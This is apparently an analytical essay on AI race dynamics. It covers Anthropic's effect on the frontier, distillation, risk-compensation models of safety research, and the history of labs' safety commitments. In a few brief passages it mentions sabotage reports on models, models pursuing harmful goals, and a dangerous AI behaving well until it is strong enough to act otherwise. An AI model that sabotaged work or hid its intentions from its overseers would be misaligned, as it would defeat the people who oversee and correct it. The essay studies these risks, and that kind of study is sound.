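Under the strictest test, which another commenter proposed, closing an overhang is clearly good only if somebody was almost certain to close it anyway, and if closing it early doesn't attract more money or lead to further discoveries. ChatGPT fails the second condition badly. The argument for closing an overhang early is also weaker in 2026 than it was in 2023, because people now most fear a jump caused by AI doing AI research. Using up the spare chips earlier gives little protection against that, and the larger stock of chips gives automated researchers more to run on.

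### Anthropic's effect on the frontier since 2025

Zarkesh thinks Anthropic accelerated the race through its own advances, distillation by Chinese developers, and pressure on OpenAI and Google to concentrate on recursive self-improvement, but he gives no figures for any of these.

One can roughly estimate the effect of Anthropic's own advances by asking how good the best available model would have been without Anthropic's. Google's Gemini briefly led in November 2025, according to Reuters, before new models from Anthropic and OpenAI overtook it. In April 2026 Anthropic announced a preview of Mythos and OpenAI announced GPT-5.5, both of which improved significantly on their predecessors, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. If Anthropic had disappeared that spring, the best available model would have been at most a few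 months less advanced.

That test is narrow, though, because competition from Anthropic may have led OpenAI to build GPT-5.5 sooner. If Anthropic had never existed, OpenAI would have faced less competitive pressure, but it might have kept the people who built GPT-3 and worked faster with them. Nobody has a good estimate of either effect.

### Distillation by Chinese developers

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Companies do it legitimately to make cheaper versions of their own models, but a competitor can also use it to copy abilities that somebody else paid to develop. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of an even larger campaign.

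In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI went further in a joint advisory on distillation. They described the practice as the core of six Chinese companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement," and wrote that it significantly shortened development, but did not estimate by how much. They reported that Moonshot had trained its Kimi K3 model on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5.

The agencies listed GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek had distilled to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after both models first appeared, so it could only have contributed to later versions. The agencies also named GPT, Gemini and Grok models as targets alongside Claude, so a Chinese developer without access to Claude would still have had others to copy. Anthropic's contribution is the extra benefit of having Claude as well, which may be considerable for coding and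 small for other skills.

Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, strongly disagreed that Chinese progress depends on distillation. He accepted that data from frontier models is a good and fairly cheap way to get a new model started on reasoning, but thought it was far from the main driver of progress. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, quoted a former research director at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called Anthropic's accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder." The Chinese state owns their newspaper, the *Global Times*. Anthropic also has an interest, since it supports export controls and competes with the companies it accused.

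Estimating how distillation has affected the Chinese lag requires knowing how large the lag would be without distillation, and measurements of the current lag don't show this. DeepSeek acknowledged that its V4 model was about three to six months behind the frontier, and the Council on Foreign Relations cited other estimates of about seven months for China as a whole. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 distinguished two ways of measuring such a gap: how long ago the leader was where the follower is now, and how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. Most published figures use the first measure.

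Distillation also doesn't advance the frontier directly. *Keeping up with the GPTs*, by the research group Epoch AI, lists it among the methods that mainly help a company with less computing power catch up, whereas overtaking the leader takes original work. But a developer that has caught up is better placed to overtake later. American companies may also speed up when they see a rival close behind, and American officials already cite China as the reason they can't pause. So Claude's outputs could make advanced AI arrive sooner everywhere. So far, there is much better evidence of the distillation than of American companies speeding up in response.

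### Pressure toward recursive self-improvement

The best evidence that Anthropic's success changes what its competitors do comes from Google. In April 2026, as Anthropic pulled ahead with Mythos, Google cofounder Sergey Brin told hundreds of employees at a meeting that DeepMind had to move faster, a person familiar with his remarks told Reuters. By August, Google had delayed its new flagship model by two months because it still lagged behind rivals in areas such as coding, and on August 5 the company reorganized its AI leadership. Three DeepMind engineers quoted in Fortune's *How stalled models, missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026) blamed the delays on a failure to prioritize coding. Coding matters because an AI that writes software well can do much of the work of building the next AI.

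The report of Brin's demand is stronger evidence than the order of model releases, because a source connects the demand to the period when Anthropic was racing ahead. But the report comes from anonymous people describing a meeting, and OpenAI was also ahead of Google.

Brin had wanted much the same thing before Mythos existed, though Anthropic may have made him more impatient. In a February 2025 memo to the Gemini team, which 9to5Google quoted from the *New York Times*, he wrote that "the final race to A.G.I. is afoot." He told employees to use Google's own AI for more of their coding, and said that AI that improved itself would lead to artificial general intelligence.

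Other companies have since begun pursuing recursive self-improvement. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reported that Lilian Weng had left Thinking Machines Lab, which she cofounded, to lead such work at OpenAI. A startup called Recursive Superintelligence had raised hundreds of millions of dollars. Another, Discovery Loop, planned to use its automated research system on its own AI designs first, with money and computing power from Google. With so many developers and investors pursuing the idea, it would probably survive without Anthropic, and Anthropic plausibly made only a modest difference to when they started.

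Some members of the safety community expect their influence on the pace of AI to shrink because the belief that artificial general intelligence could be built soon is now common. In the 2010s they made up a large share of the few people who held it, so their actions mattered a great deal. Others reply that Anthropic's staff took recursive self-improvement seriously while most researchers still found it embarrassing, and that this helped the company catch up from far behind.

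A modest difference in timing could matter more here than it did with ChatGPT. METR found that Anthropic had doubled its pace of development. If pressure from Anthropic led a rival to double its own pace six months earlier than it otherwise would have, the rival would gain six months of progress at its old pace, which is more than anyone in the 2023 exchange attributed to the release of ChatGPT. Google's internal plans from before and after April 2026 would be the best evidence of whether anything like this has happened, especially if they show when and why the company moved researchers and computing power to automated AI research.

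## Whether safety research lowers risk or buys speed

The earlier arrival of advanced AI would matter less if the people who caused it had also made each step toward it much less dangerous, as safety research is meant to do. But a developer who believes the technology has become safer may build it faster, and the faster pace can offset some or all of the safety gained. Taking more risk in response to a safety measure is called risk compensation, and economists have argued about it for fifty years, mostly in connection with cars.

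### Seat belts and pedestrians

In 1966 the US government began requiring seat belts and other safety devices in cars. Engineering studies implied that annual highway deaths would have been 20 percent higher without them. In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), the economist Sam Peltzman compared the actual death rate with an estimate of the rate without the rules and found no benefit. He concluded that drivers' behavior had offset the devices almost completely. He found evidence that the rules had saved some people inside cars, but that more pedestrians had died and more nonfatal accidents had happened. He attributed this to drivers taking more chances because a crash would hurt them less.

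A driver who speeds up arrives earlier and may reasonably think that worth the risk, but pedestrians get only the danger. Similarly, a lab that builds faster because its models seem safer earns more revenue, while most of the people at risk have no say in the choice.

Peltzman's statistics have not held up well. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, cited other research that found belts and safer designs had substantially reduced deaths among people in cars. *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* reports that his equations were unstable when a critic reconstructed them. Peltzman has called the paper "a primitive piece of work." In *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, an interview with Chris Strong, he said that he would ask an undergraduate who handed it in today to redo it. He added that his critics accept that drivers respond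 to safety rules and dispute only how much.

People do not seem to drive much less carefully when they wear seat belts. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) found that belt use reduced total traffic deaths, though by less than the government's estimate, and found no significant evidence that drivers compensated by taking more risks. *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) repeated that work with 22 more years of data. Where police could stop a driver just for not wearing a belt, deaths among people in cars fell by 5 to 9 percent. Deaths among pedestrians and cyclists did not rise in most of the calculations, but they did in a few, such as when populous states were given more weight, so some drivers may have compensated a little.

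Other devices may have fared worse. In *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research* (2026), Maheshri and Winston cite their earlier finding that riskier driving appeared to offset the benefits of the first airbags and antilock brakes. They also explain why compensation is hard to measure. Crash tests suggested that a belt cuts the risk of a fatal accident by 45 percent, but they can't measure whether belted drivers choose to drive faster. Police reports cover only drivers who crashed. Maheshri and Winston put more trust in comparisons between states, though these can answer fewer questions.

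The effect of AI safety research is hard to assess, because tests on a finished model don't measure how the results change a company's plans, and incident reports don't record the incidents that were prevented. Safety research may also help companies move faster. Antilock brakes give a driver more control, which is useful for driving fast, whereas a seat belt helps only in a crash. Airbags don't fit this pattern. A technique such as RLHF, which makes an AI model both safer and more useful, is more like antilock brakes than a seat belt.

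### How much speed a safety gain buys

A short formula shows how much compensation it takes to cancel a safety gain. Let r be the risk in each unit of AI development, and let v be the pace, in units per year. Suppose developers choose a faster pace when each unit is safer:

v = k·r^(−ε)

Here k is a constant that sets the scale, and ε measures how strongly the pace responds to danger. If ε is 0.5, a 1 percent fall in r makes development about half a percent faster. Economists would call ε the price elasticity of demand for development, with danger as the price. The risk per year is the risk per unit times the number of units:

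r·v = k·r^(1−ε)

Now suppose safety researchers halve r.

| ε | Pace | Total risk per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Unchanged | Falls by 50 percent |
| 0.5 | Rises by 41 percent | Falls by 29 percent |
| 1 | Doubles | Unchanged |
| 1.5 | Nearly triples | Rises by 41 percent |
| 2 | Quadruples | Doubles |

Safety research lowers the yearly risk whenever ε is below 1. Peltzman's claim about cars implies that ε was about 1, and the later work on seat belts implies a much smaller value.

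For AI, ε depends on what is holding developers back. If they are already going as fast as money, chips and talent allow, making the technology safer can't speed them up much, and safety research is nearly all gain. If they are held back mainly by fear of an accident, a safety breakthrough lets them go faster. This is awkward for the campaign to slow AI down, because labs that take the danger more seriously can be expected to speed up more when it seems to shrink.

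A developer who sets a fixed limit on acceptable risk and goes as fast as the limit allows has an ε of exactly 1. Halving the risk of each step lets that developer take twice as many steps. Policies that allow a more capable model once adequate safeguards exist work somewhat like this. Anthropic made Mythos generally available after building stronger protections against hacking, so in that case safety work brought the release forward. This arrangement can still be good if the limit is low enough, but the public's protection then comes from the limit, and better safeguards mostly benefit the company and its customers.

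The formula also has two weaknesses, with opposite implications. It gives the risk per year, while many people care about the total risk on the way to some level of capability. If the number of steps to that level is fixed, halving the risk of each step halves the total risk, regardless of speed. Speed then does harm only if it makes each step more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that it does, because racing leaves less time to study models at each level of capability and draws both people and AI systems away from safety work.

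The second weakness is that developers respond to the risk they perceive, which may differ from the actual risk. Suppose a misleading test convinces a lab that r has halved when it hasn't changed. For any ε above zero, the lab speeds up and total risk rises. At an ε of 0.5, which looked harmless in the table, total risk rises by 41 percent.

Nobody has measured ε for a frontier lab. The best evidence would be internal schedules showing how training and release dates changed after good or bad safety results. Public events give only hints. Amodei cited the break-in at Hugging Face when he argued for slower development, and Anthropic has delayed its next large training run, so perceived danger seems to affect the pace somewhat. But the incident also changed the politics of AI, which could also have slowed the pace.

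In the laboratory game described in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants competed in pairs and chose between safe development and a faster, unsafe kind that put their own winnings at risk. They often chose the unsafe kind, even in the riskiest version, where the maximum risk was 0.9. Participants who were behind chose it more often than those who were ahead, and when both members of a pair had just chosen it, they were likely to choose it again. If labs behave like this, a developer's pace depends heavily on its rivals, which would suggest a low ε. However, people risking small winnings may behave differently from people risking a company.

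### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out the best-known mathematical model of an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a random level of skill, c, between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each then chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works properly.

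In the model, a team gets 1 if it builds a successful AI and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that a disaster in the model hurts every team equally. The teams cut corners even though they would suffer from a disaster themselves.

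In the simplest version, nobody knows how skilled any team is, including their own. A team that trims its safety slightly gains a better chance of winning and accepts a slightly higher chance of disaster if it wins. These balance when

s = μ/(e·n)

where n is the number of teams. (If the formula gives more than 1, everyone chooses complete safety.) More teams and more enmity both reduce safety. A larger μ increases it, because skill then decides the race and cutting corners gains little.

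Armstrong and his coauthors also solved the model for teams that know their own skill, and for teams that know everybody's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 2:

| What teams know | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody's skill | 0 percent | 60 percent | 0 percent | 20 percent |
| Their own skill | 33 percent | 67 percent | 19 percent | 44 percent |
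| Everyone's skill | 42 percent | 67 percent | 23 percent | 45 percent |

Going from two teams to five greatly raises the chance of disaster in every row, which supports the critics who blame safety-motivated founders for adding competitors. Halving the enmity lowers the chance a good deal, which is relevant to Zarkesh's complaint that Anthropic has reasons to think badly of its rivals. Extra teams reduce the danger, however, when teams know only their own skill and skill matters a great deal, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team is less likely to win a crowded race. With μ (the importance of skill) at 6 and e (enmity) at 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from about 2 percent with two teams to about half a percent with five.

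Information is harmful in this model because a team can use it to judge when cutting corners would be to its advantage. A leader who learns that a rival is close behind drops precautions to stay ahead. A team with no information has to choose its precautions for the average case.

In the model, safety research that halves the speed teams give up for any given level of safety has the same effect as doubling μ. With five hostile teams that don't know anyone's skill, including their own, it lowers the chance of disaster from 60 to 20 percent. Such research always lowers the risk in this model if the set of teams stays the same. But if it also makes AI so much more reliable and profitable that five more teams join, the chance goes back to 60 percent. Whether safety research helps therefore depends partly on whether it attracts new competitors, but the 2013 model treats the number of teams as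 fixed.

### Races in which firms can slow down

The teams in the 2013 model choose once and cannot respond to each other afterwards. Two papers from autumn 2026 model developers who choose how fast to go, and these are more directly relevant to risk compensation.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can race, pause or choose any speed in between. The highest safe level of capability rises steadily as safety knowledge improves. No disaster occurs while both firms stay at or below that level. Once either firm exceeds it, both face a constant risk of a disaster that would end their profits. Each firm earns more as its own AI improves and less as its rival's does.

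When the danger above the safe level is low, the firms race. When it is high, they keep pace with safety knowledge, because racing costs too much. In between, either outcome can last, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. For a firm whose own progress raises its profits at rate α, whose rival's progress lowers them at rate β, and where safety knowledge advances at a fraction g of top speed, the boundaries are

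(1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α

If α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. When the danger above the safe level is a constant 0.6, two firms at the safe level can keep pace with that level indefinitely and face no risk of disaster. But if safety researchers cut the danger by a third, to 0.4, either firm does better by racing. Both firms then go above the safe level and stay there, and the chance of a disaster within five units of time is 86 percent. This is an extreme form of risk compensation, because making each moment above the safe level less dangerous leads the firms to spend all their time there.

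Faster progress in safety knowledge has the opposite effect. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the boundaries fall to 0.2 and 0.4. At a danger of 0.6, keeping pace is then stable and racing no longer is. In this model, emergency measures that make it less disastrous to run ahead of understanding can encourage firms to do so, while research that raises the level at which AI is safe reduces what a firm gains by running ahead. Real projects often do some of each, and the actual industry is very different from two profit-maximizing firms with perfectly steady safety progress. Fudenberg and Koh also note that firms that cared about harm to the public would find restraint easier.

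*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race among three labs. It assumes that labs at full speed take 18 months to go from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses top human experts, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. In the model, a common rule on how much computing power goes to capability research lengthens that period to 69 months and lowers the chance of catastrophe to about 4 percent.

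Safety research alone lowers the risk much less than an agreement about speed does. If every lab spends 25 percent of its computing power on safety instead of 5 percent, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 54 percent. Gan's formulas imply that it would fall to about 46 percent if the labs kept to their original speed. The difference is presumably due to risk compensation, since each lab has less reason to hold back when there is less danger. The faster race cancels about a fifth of the reduction in hazard, which corresponds to an ε of roughly 0.3 in the simple formula. Safety research is still clearly worthwhile, even in a scenario built around reckless competition.

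Competition is dangerous in the newer models, as it is in Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 model, but the models differ on whether it is safer for rivals to know each other's progress. Fudenberg and Koh find that secrecy makes restraint harder, because a firm that hides its best models can build a long lead before its rival notices. In Gan's model, labs that published every capability finding at once would slow to the pace they would choose if they coordinated, since none could get ahead. The results differ because teams in the 2013 model could use information only to decide whether to cut corners, while firms that interact over time can also use it to catch a rival that abandons restraint. The newer assumption is more realistic because labs now watch each other continuously, and it supports putting METR's staff inside several companies. Publishing everything is harder to recommend because,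 as Gan notes, real publication comes late, leaves things out, and reaches foreign rivals.

### Safety scores that rise with capability

All these models treat safety as separate from capability. Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested whether safety benchmarks measure something separate from capability. They collected the scores of several dozen language models on standard tests of ability, such as mathematics and general knowledge, and combined them into a single capability score for each model, using a statistical method that finds the one dimension along which the models differ most. Then they checked how closely the models' ranking on each safety benchmark matched their ranking on capability.

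Scores on a widely used test of truthfulness and on a test of ethical knowledge were closely correlated with models' general capability, at around 0.8, where 1 would mean identical rankings. A company could improve its score on either test just by training a bigger model. Other measures, including some of bias and flattery of users, had weak or negative correlations with capability. On tests of knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models did distinctly worse because they knew more. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and his coauthors recommended that anyone proposing a safety benchmark report its correlation with capability.

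A high correlation shows that truthfulness tends to improve without special effort, so safety funding probably does more good elsewhere. It doesn't prove that research on truthfulness makes models more capable, or that truthfulness is unimportant. The correlation also makes the simple model's flattering test a practical worry. If a lab's safety scores rise with every new model, its staff may conclude that risk is falling when they have measured only ability. The study covered only models from 2024 or earlier, so someone would have to repeat it with current models and safety tests to know which scores still rise without special effort.

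### Whether to keep safety research secret

If some safety research also helps capabilities, researchers might do better to keep it private. MIRI adopted this view in 2018, when it announced that most of its results would stay internal unless it explicitly decided to release them. Nate Soares later extended the advice to interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. He still supported the research, but urged people to keep it closed if it began to yield insights that could significantly advance AI capabilities.

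*I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried That Would Advance Timelines* is a polemic against this caution. It argues that researchers had come to treat slower AI as an end in itself. Anyone who knows how to build a general AI that does what people want must know something about building a general AI, so avoiding every idea with a commercial use means avoiding the ideas most likely to work. The essay adds that secrecy keeps safety research from the people who build the most powerful systems, and that the world gets only a small delay in return. It quotes a researcher with experience of MIRI's policy who came to think it overcautious. The policy rested on a fear that a useful way of thinking would spread from MIRI to other alignment researchers and then to OpenAI, and the researcher thought there had not been enough evidence for this.

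A rough calculation supports the essay's case against secrecy. Suppose ten people work on capabilities for every one on safety, all are equally able, and secrecy would halve the output of safety research. Even if every safety researcher switched to capabilities, that field would grow by only 10 percent. On these numbers, secrecy could hardly ever do more good than harm.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that everyone's work has an average effect. A few safety-motivated people at OpenAI did much of the early work on RLHF and scaling, so a headcount taken in 2017 would have greatly underestimated their influence. The argument is better suited to 2026, when the labs employ thousands of people and most safety papers probably add little to what the labs' engineers already know.

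A more useful test compares how much time safety and capabilities research each have left. Suppose alignment needs ten more years of work and dangerous AI is six years away, so safety will be four years late. Publishing a result that makes both kinds of research 5 percent faster would save about half a year of safety work and bring dangerous AI about a third of a year closer, leaving safety slightly less late. With the same gain for safety, the result would do net harm only if it sped up capabilities by more than about 8 percent. The numbers are invented, but the example illustrates how a paper can help capabilities and still be worth publishing.

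A commenter on the essay defended secrecy in particular cases. Suppose a researcher has an idea that, if true, everyone building advanced AI will eventually have to discover. The researcher can work on it quietly, wait until somebody else publishes it, and then discuss the safety implications freely. Little progress is lost this way if the researcher can work on the idea alone, but a lot is lost if it needs many people. The commenter admitted that these decisions were stressful and that they never knew which were right, but still preferred deciding case by case to any blanket policy.

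Researchers can also share only part of a result. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, suggested a journal that would verify a discovery and announce that it exists without giving details, so its author still gets the credit. Physicists led by Leo Szilard made a similar arrangement in the 1940s to keep nuclear research from helping Germany, but they had a clear enemy and a war to justify it. An AI researcher can take a secret to a rival lab by changing jobs, so a lab that wants to keep its safety research from speeding up the race must do more than withhold it from publication.

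### The doomed rock climber

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, go further and ask whether preventing accidents is a mistake. They begin with a rock climber who is four feet off the ground and certain to fall. She asks for chalk, which would improve her grip and let her climb higher before she falls. Refusing would be kinder, because a fall from four feet breaks a few bones, while a fall from higher up may kill her.

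The argument about AI has the same structure:

1. A serious safety failure will happen at some point.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the result is likely to be.
3. Safety measures postpone the first failure until AI is more powerful.
4. People shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse.

The argument's conclusion is that people shouldn't make AI safer. A failure here means something like an event that kills at least 10,000 people. The argument is presented as a puzzle, and anyone who dislikes the conclusion has to say which premise is false. It doesn't extend to sterilizing surgical instruments, since clean instruments don't grow more dangerous with time.

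The first premise is the easiest to reject. Suppose AI without safety measures is certain to fail when it can do 10 units of damage, and AI with them would fail only later, when it can do 15. If the later failure is also certain, the measures make things worse. But if they reduce its probability to below two-thirds, the expected damage is less than 10 and they are worth having. So the argument assumes that safety measures can only postpone failure.

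Cappelen and colleagues give three good reasons to doubt that safety will keep up with unlimited growth in AI's power. Every safeguard depends on fallible people, such as programmers and regulators. Near-perfect safety requires precision, whereas almost any random use of great power does damage. And even if AI strengthens safeguards and threats equally, the balance between them will fluctuate, and one bad moment late in the process could be enough to cause disaster. These reasons are less persuasive if somebody stops the growth, and a world that limited AI's capabilities would be better off with safety research.

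The paper also considers the reply that people learn from accidents, and answers that if chalk is a bad idea on one climb, it is a bad idea on every climb. This overlooks that a climber who learns from the first fall starts the second climb in a different position. The paper concedes that it has no decisive answer to the view that a bad enough first failure would end climbing for good.

Cappelen and Hawthorne later built a strategy on a similar idea in a paper with Simon Goldstein. As Sterri and Skjelbred explain in *Automation and Its Discontents*, the three argue that preventing accidents may be dangerous because accidents are what would persuade the public to ban advanced AI. On this view, safety advocates might do better to let accidents happen and use them to campaign for a ban.

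Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that it is ethical to let AI accidents happen in the hope of getting a ban, because this would expose people to serious harm now for a ban that might never come and might not be needed. They also doubt that it would work. A company can describe a small accident as a glitch it has since fixed, and a very large one might come too late for a ban to help. There may be no warning if a dangerous AI behaves well until it is strong enough not to need to. And people who did nothing to prevent an accident have little credibility when they campaign about it. Sterri and Skjelbred propose letting AI take jobs quickly instead, so that angry workers demand a ban. This has some of the same faults. They admit that it might mean supporting faster automation for a while, and that it could lead to authoritarian government rather than a ban.

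The break-in at Hugging Face was a small test of whether accidents produce restraint. Coxon thought it had made a slower pace easier to agree on, and several leaders of AI companies have since spoken in favor of one. But the accord that six companies signed at the White House on September 29, 2026, requires safety controls and audits and, as Gan points out, doesn't limit speed. So far the accident has led to more of the safety work that the argument warns against, and has not led to a ban.

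## Whether safety commitments hold when they are costly

Without a ban or a legal limit on how fast AI is developed, restraint in building the most advanced systems depends largely on what AI companies have promised and whether they keep those promises when doing so requires sacrifice. In 2023 Anthropic committed to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models, and in February 2026 it dropped that commitment. Nine months later it announced a delay to a major training run, though its policy no longer contained a promise to pause. Sociologists have two established explanations of how organizations drift from their stated purposes, and neither fits both decisions easily.

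### Goal displacement and decoupling

In *Political Parties* (1911), Robert Michels studied Europe's socialist parties, above all the German Social Democratic Party. To challenge the state, the party built up newspapers, funds and a staff of paid officials. The officials then depended on the party for their living, and they grew cautious because a bold challenge might have led the government to suppress it. They came to treat the party's survival as an end in itself, at the expense of its original purpose, which sociologists call goal displacement.

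A safety-motivated lab seeks a place at the frontier as a means to safety. If Michels' account applies, the lab's leaders will keep safety pledges that require little sacrifice and give up those that threaten its growth or its lead. Each time, they may sincerely believe that safety requires staying ahead.

Merton described another version in *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality* (1940). Officials trained to follow rules come to value the rules for their own sake, and apply them even when this defeats the rules' purpose. Lab staff with this problem would keep following the letter of a pledge after it had stopped making anyone safer.

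John Meyer and Brian Rowan offered the other explanation in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). They argued that organizations adopt many formal structures because outsiders expect them, and that these structures often get in the way of the work. Managers cope by letting practice differ from formal policy, a lasting gap called decoupling. A school, for example, can have certified teachers and an approved curriculum while hardly anyone inspects what happens in the classroom. A lab that decoupled would have an impressive safety policy with vague goals and little inspection. It would have no reason to withdraw a pledge, because the pledge wouldn't constrain anyone.

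| Promise or decision | Cost of keeping it | What happened | Reason given |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, 2023: pause if safeguards fall behind | Losing ground to rivals | Anthropic widened the exceptions in 2024 and dropped the promise in 2026 | A pause by one company would let less careful developers lead |
| Anthropic, 2023: stronger safeguards for more dangerous models | "Reasonable," by its own account | Kept from May 2025, after it narrowed the security standard | It called the change minor |
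| Anthropic, 2025: a written safety case once a model can replace a junior researcher | Possible delays | Dropped in 2026, two weeks after it judged its newest model to be below the threshold | Capability thresholds had proved ambiguous |
| Anthropic, 2025: a sabotage report for each much stronger model | Staff time | Kept for the next such model | None needed |
| Anthropic: end zero data retention | Business customers | Reversed by November 2026 | Competition, according to a former employee |
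| OpenAI, 2023: a fifth of its computing power for one safety team | Less for products | The team reportedly never got close to that, and OpenAI closed it in 2024 | Its work would continue across the company |
| OpenAI, 2019: nonprofit control and capped profits | Harder fundraising | The nonprofit kept control, but the caps went in 2025 | The need for capital |

On the whole, the companies kept the promises that were easier to keep and revised the harder ones, much as Michels would have predicted. The table isn't a representative sample, though, because people are more likely to notice and discuss a broken promise than one a company quietly keeps.

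### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its responsible scaling policy (RSP) on September 19, 2023. The policy set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which required stricter safeguards for more dangerous capabilities. PC Gamer quoted Anthropic as writing that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures couldn't keep up.

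Anthropic's promise to pause had an exception from the start. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund of the research group GovAI, traces how the exception grew. In 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a clearly bad actor racing toward imminent global catastrophe. The second version of the policy, in October 2024, let Anthropic lower its safeguards if any other developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections, but required it to then press the US government to regulate. That version ended the promise to pause regardless of what rivals did, sixteen months before the change made headlines.

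The exception was in a footnote, and many people continued to think the promise was binding. Williams and Freund say Anthropic gave that impression and failed to correct it. This is the best evidence of decoupling in the policy's history, because the company's reputation rested on a stricter promise than the one it had made. The evidence is weaker than in the classic cases, since anyone could read the footnote.

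Anthropic has sometimes changed its safety rules when they proved hard to meet, but it has done so in public. It keeps a public log of these changes, which also includes some of its lapses. In 2024 it admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. The delay matters very little, but the omission matters more because a weak test can miss a dangerous capability. Anthropic judged the risk from both lapses to be minimal, and it lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six. On May 14, 2025, the same month it first put ASL-3 safeguards into force, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that its ASL-3 security standard had to cover.

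By February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was close to a threshold in the company's safety policy. On February 10 Anthropic reported that the model could not yet fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, but conceded that ruling out this ability with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult." If the model had reached the threshold, the company would have had to make a detailed case that it had reduced the risk of a model pursuing harmful goals. Anthropic also published a report on the model's potential for sabotage, as it had promised. On February 24 it released version 3.0 of the policy, which removed both the threshold and the duty to make the case. The remaining research threshold is much higher. It applies to AI that can compress two years of progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one.

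This timing fits goal displacement well, because the company dropped an obligation shortly before it might have had to meet it. But it also fits one of Anthropic's own arguments for the rewrite, which is that a company that must take expensive precautions once a model crosses a threshold has an incentive to decide that the model hasn't crossed it. Removing the threshold removes both that incentive and the expense.

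Anthropic (2026) gave three further reasons. First, its tests often couldn't show whether a model had passed a threshold. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but a long laboratory trial hadn't shown that the risk was high. Second, politicians had turned against regulation. Third, one company might be unable to build some of the safeguards planned for later levels, such as security against the most capable state hackers. Fortune (2026) quoted Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, as saying that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" while competitors pressed ahead.

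Anthropic had rivals in 2023 too, so competition alone can't explain why a promise that was sensible then had become unwise. The company says it had expected help from governments, which it hoped would see the danger and coordinate the hardest safeguards by the time its models became this capable. That is a real change in circumstances, or at least a failed forecast. It also means that the original promise depended on an assumption many readers never noticed.

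Under version 3.0, Anthropic keeps its existing safeguards whatever its rivals do. It recommends stronger ones for the whole industry, and will adopt them if others do or if it has a clear lead. Previously it started from the stronger safeguards and could relax them if rivals didn't match them. The company also promised to publish a risk report every three to six months and a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals, and to try to match any rival's better safeguards at similar cost. By April it had met two of the roadmap's goals. That month it let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, trustees who help oversee the company, request outside reviews of the risk reports.

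Williams and Freund disliked the new version at first but came to prefer it. They thought Anthropic could keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the exception, or drop it and explain why. They preferred the last, partly because they had never thought a pause likely. But they still saw value in the old promise. Under it, releasing a model without adequate safeguards would have been a public scandal, and a pause would have been a believable warning because it was costly. A report in which Anthropic calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies going ahead won't have the same effect. They proposed commitments that Anthropic could easily have added, such as a minimum staff for its safety goals.

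Anthropic can defend itself using Merton's version of goal displacement, in which keeping a rule that no longer reduces danger is also a failure. There is also evidence against continued decoupling. Anthropic noted that it could have made compliance easy by defining the higher safety levels loosely, but said this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical review, credits the company with admitting the change openly when it could have broken the commitments silently. Michels' version could still apply, however, because a company can be honest about putting its own position first.

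In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei made a different promise. He wrote that he believes AI can be built safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop." Outsiders could partly check the 2023 promise against tests and safeguards, but the new one depends on the beliefs of people who would lose a great deal by changing their minds.

### Customers' data, computing power and nonprofit control

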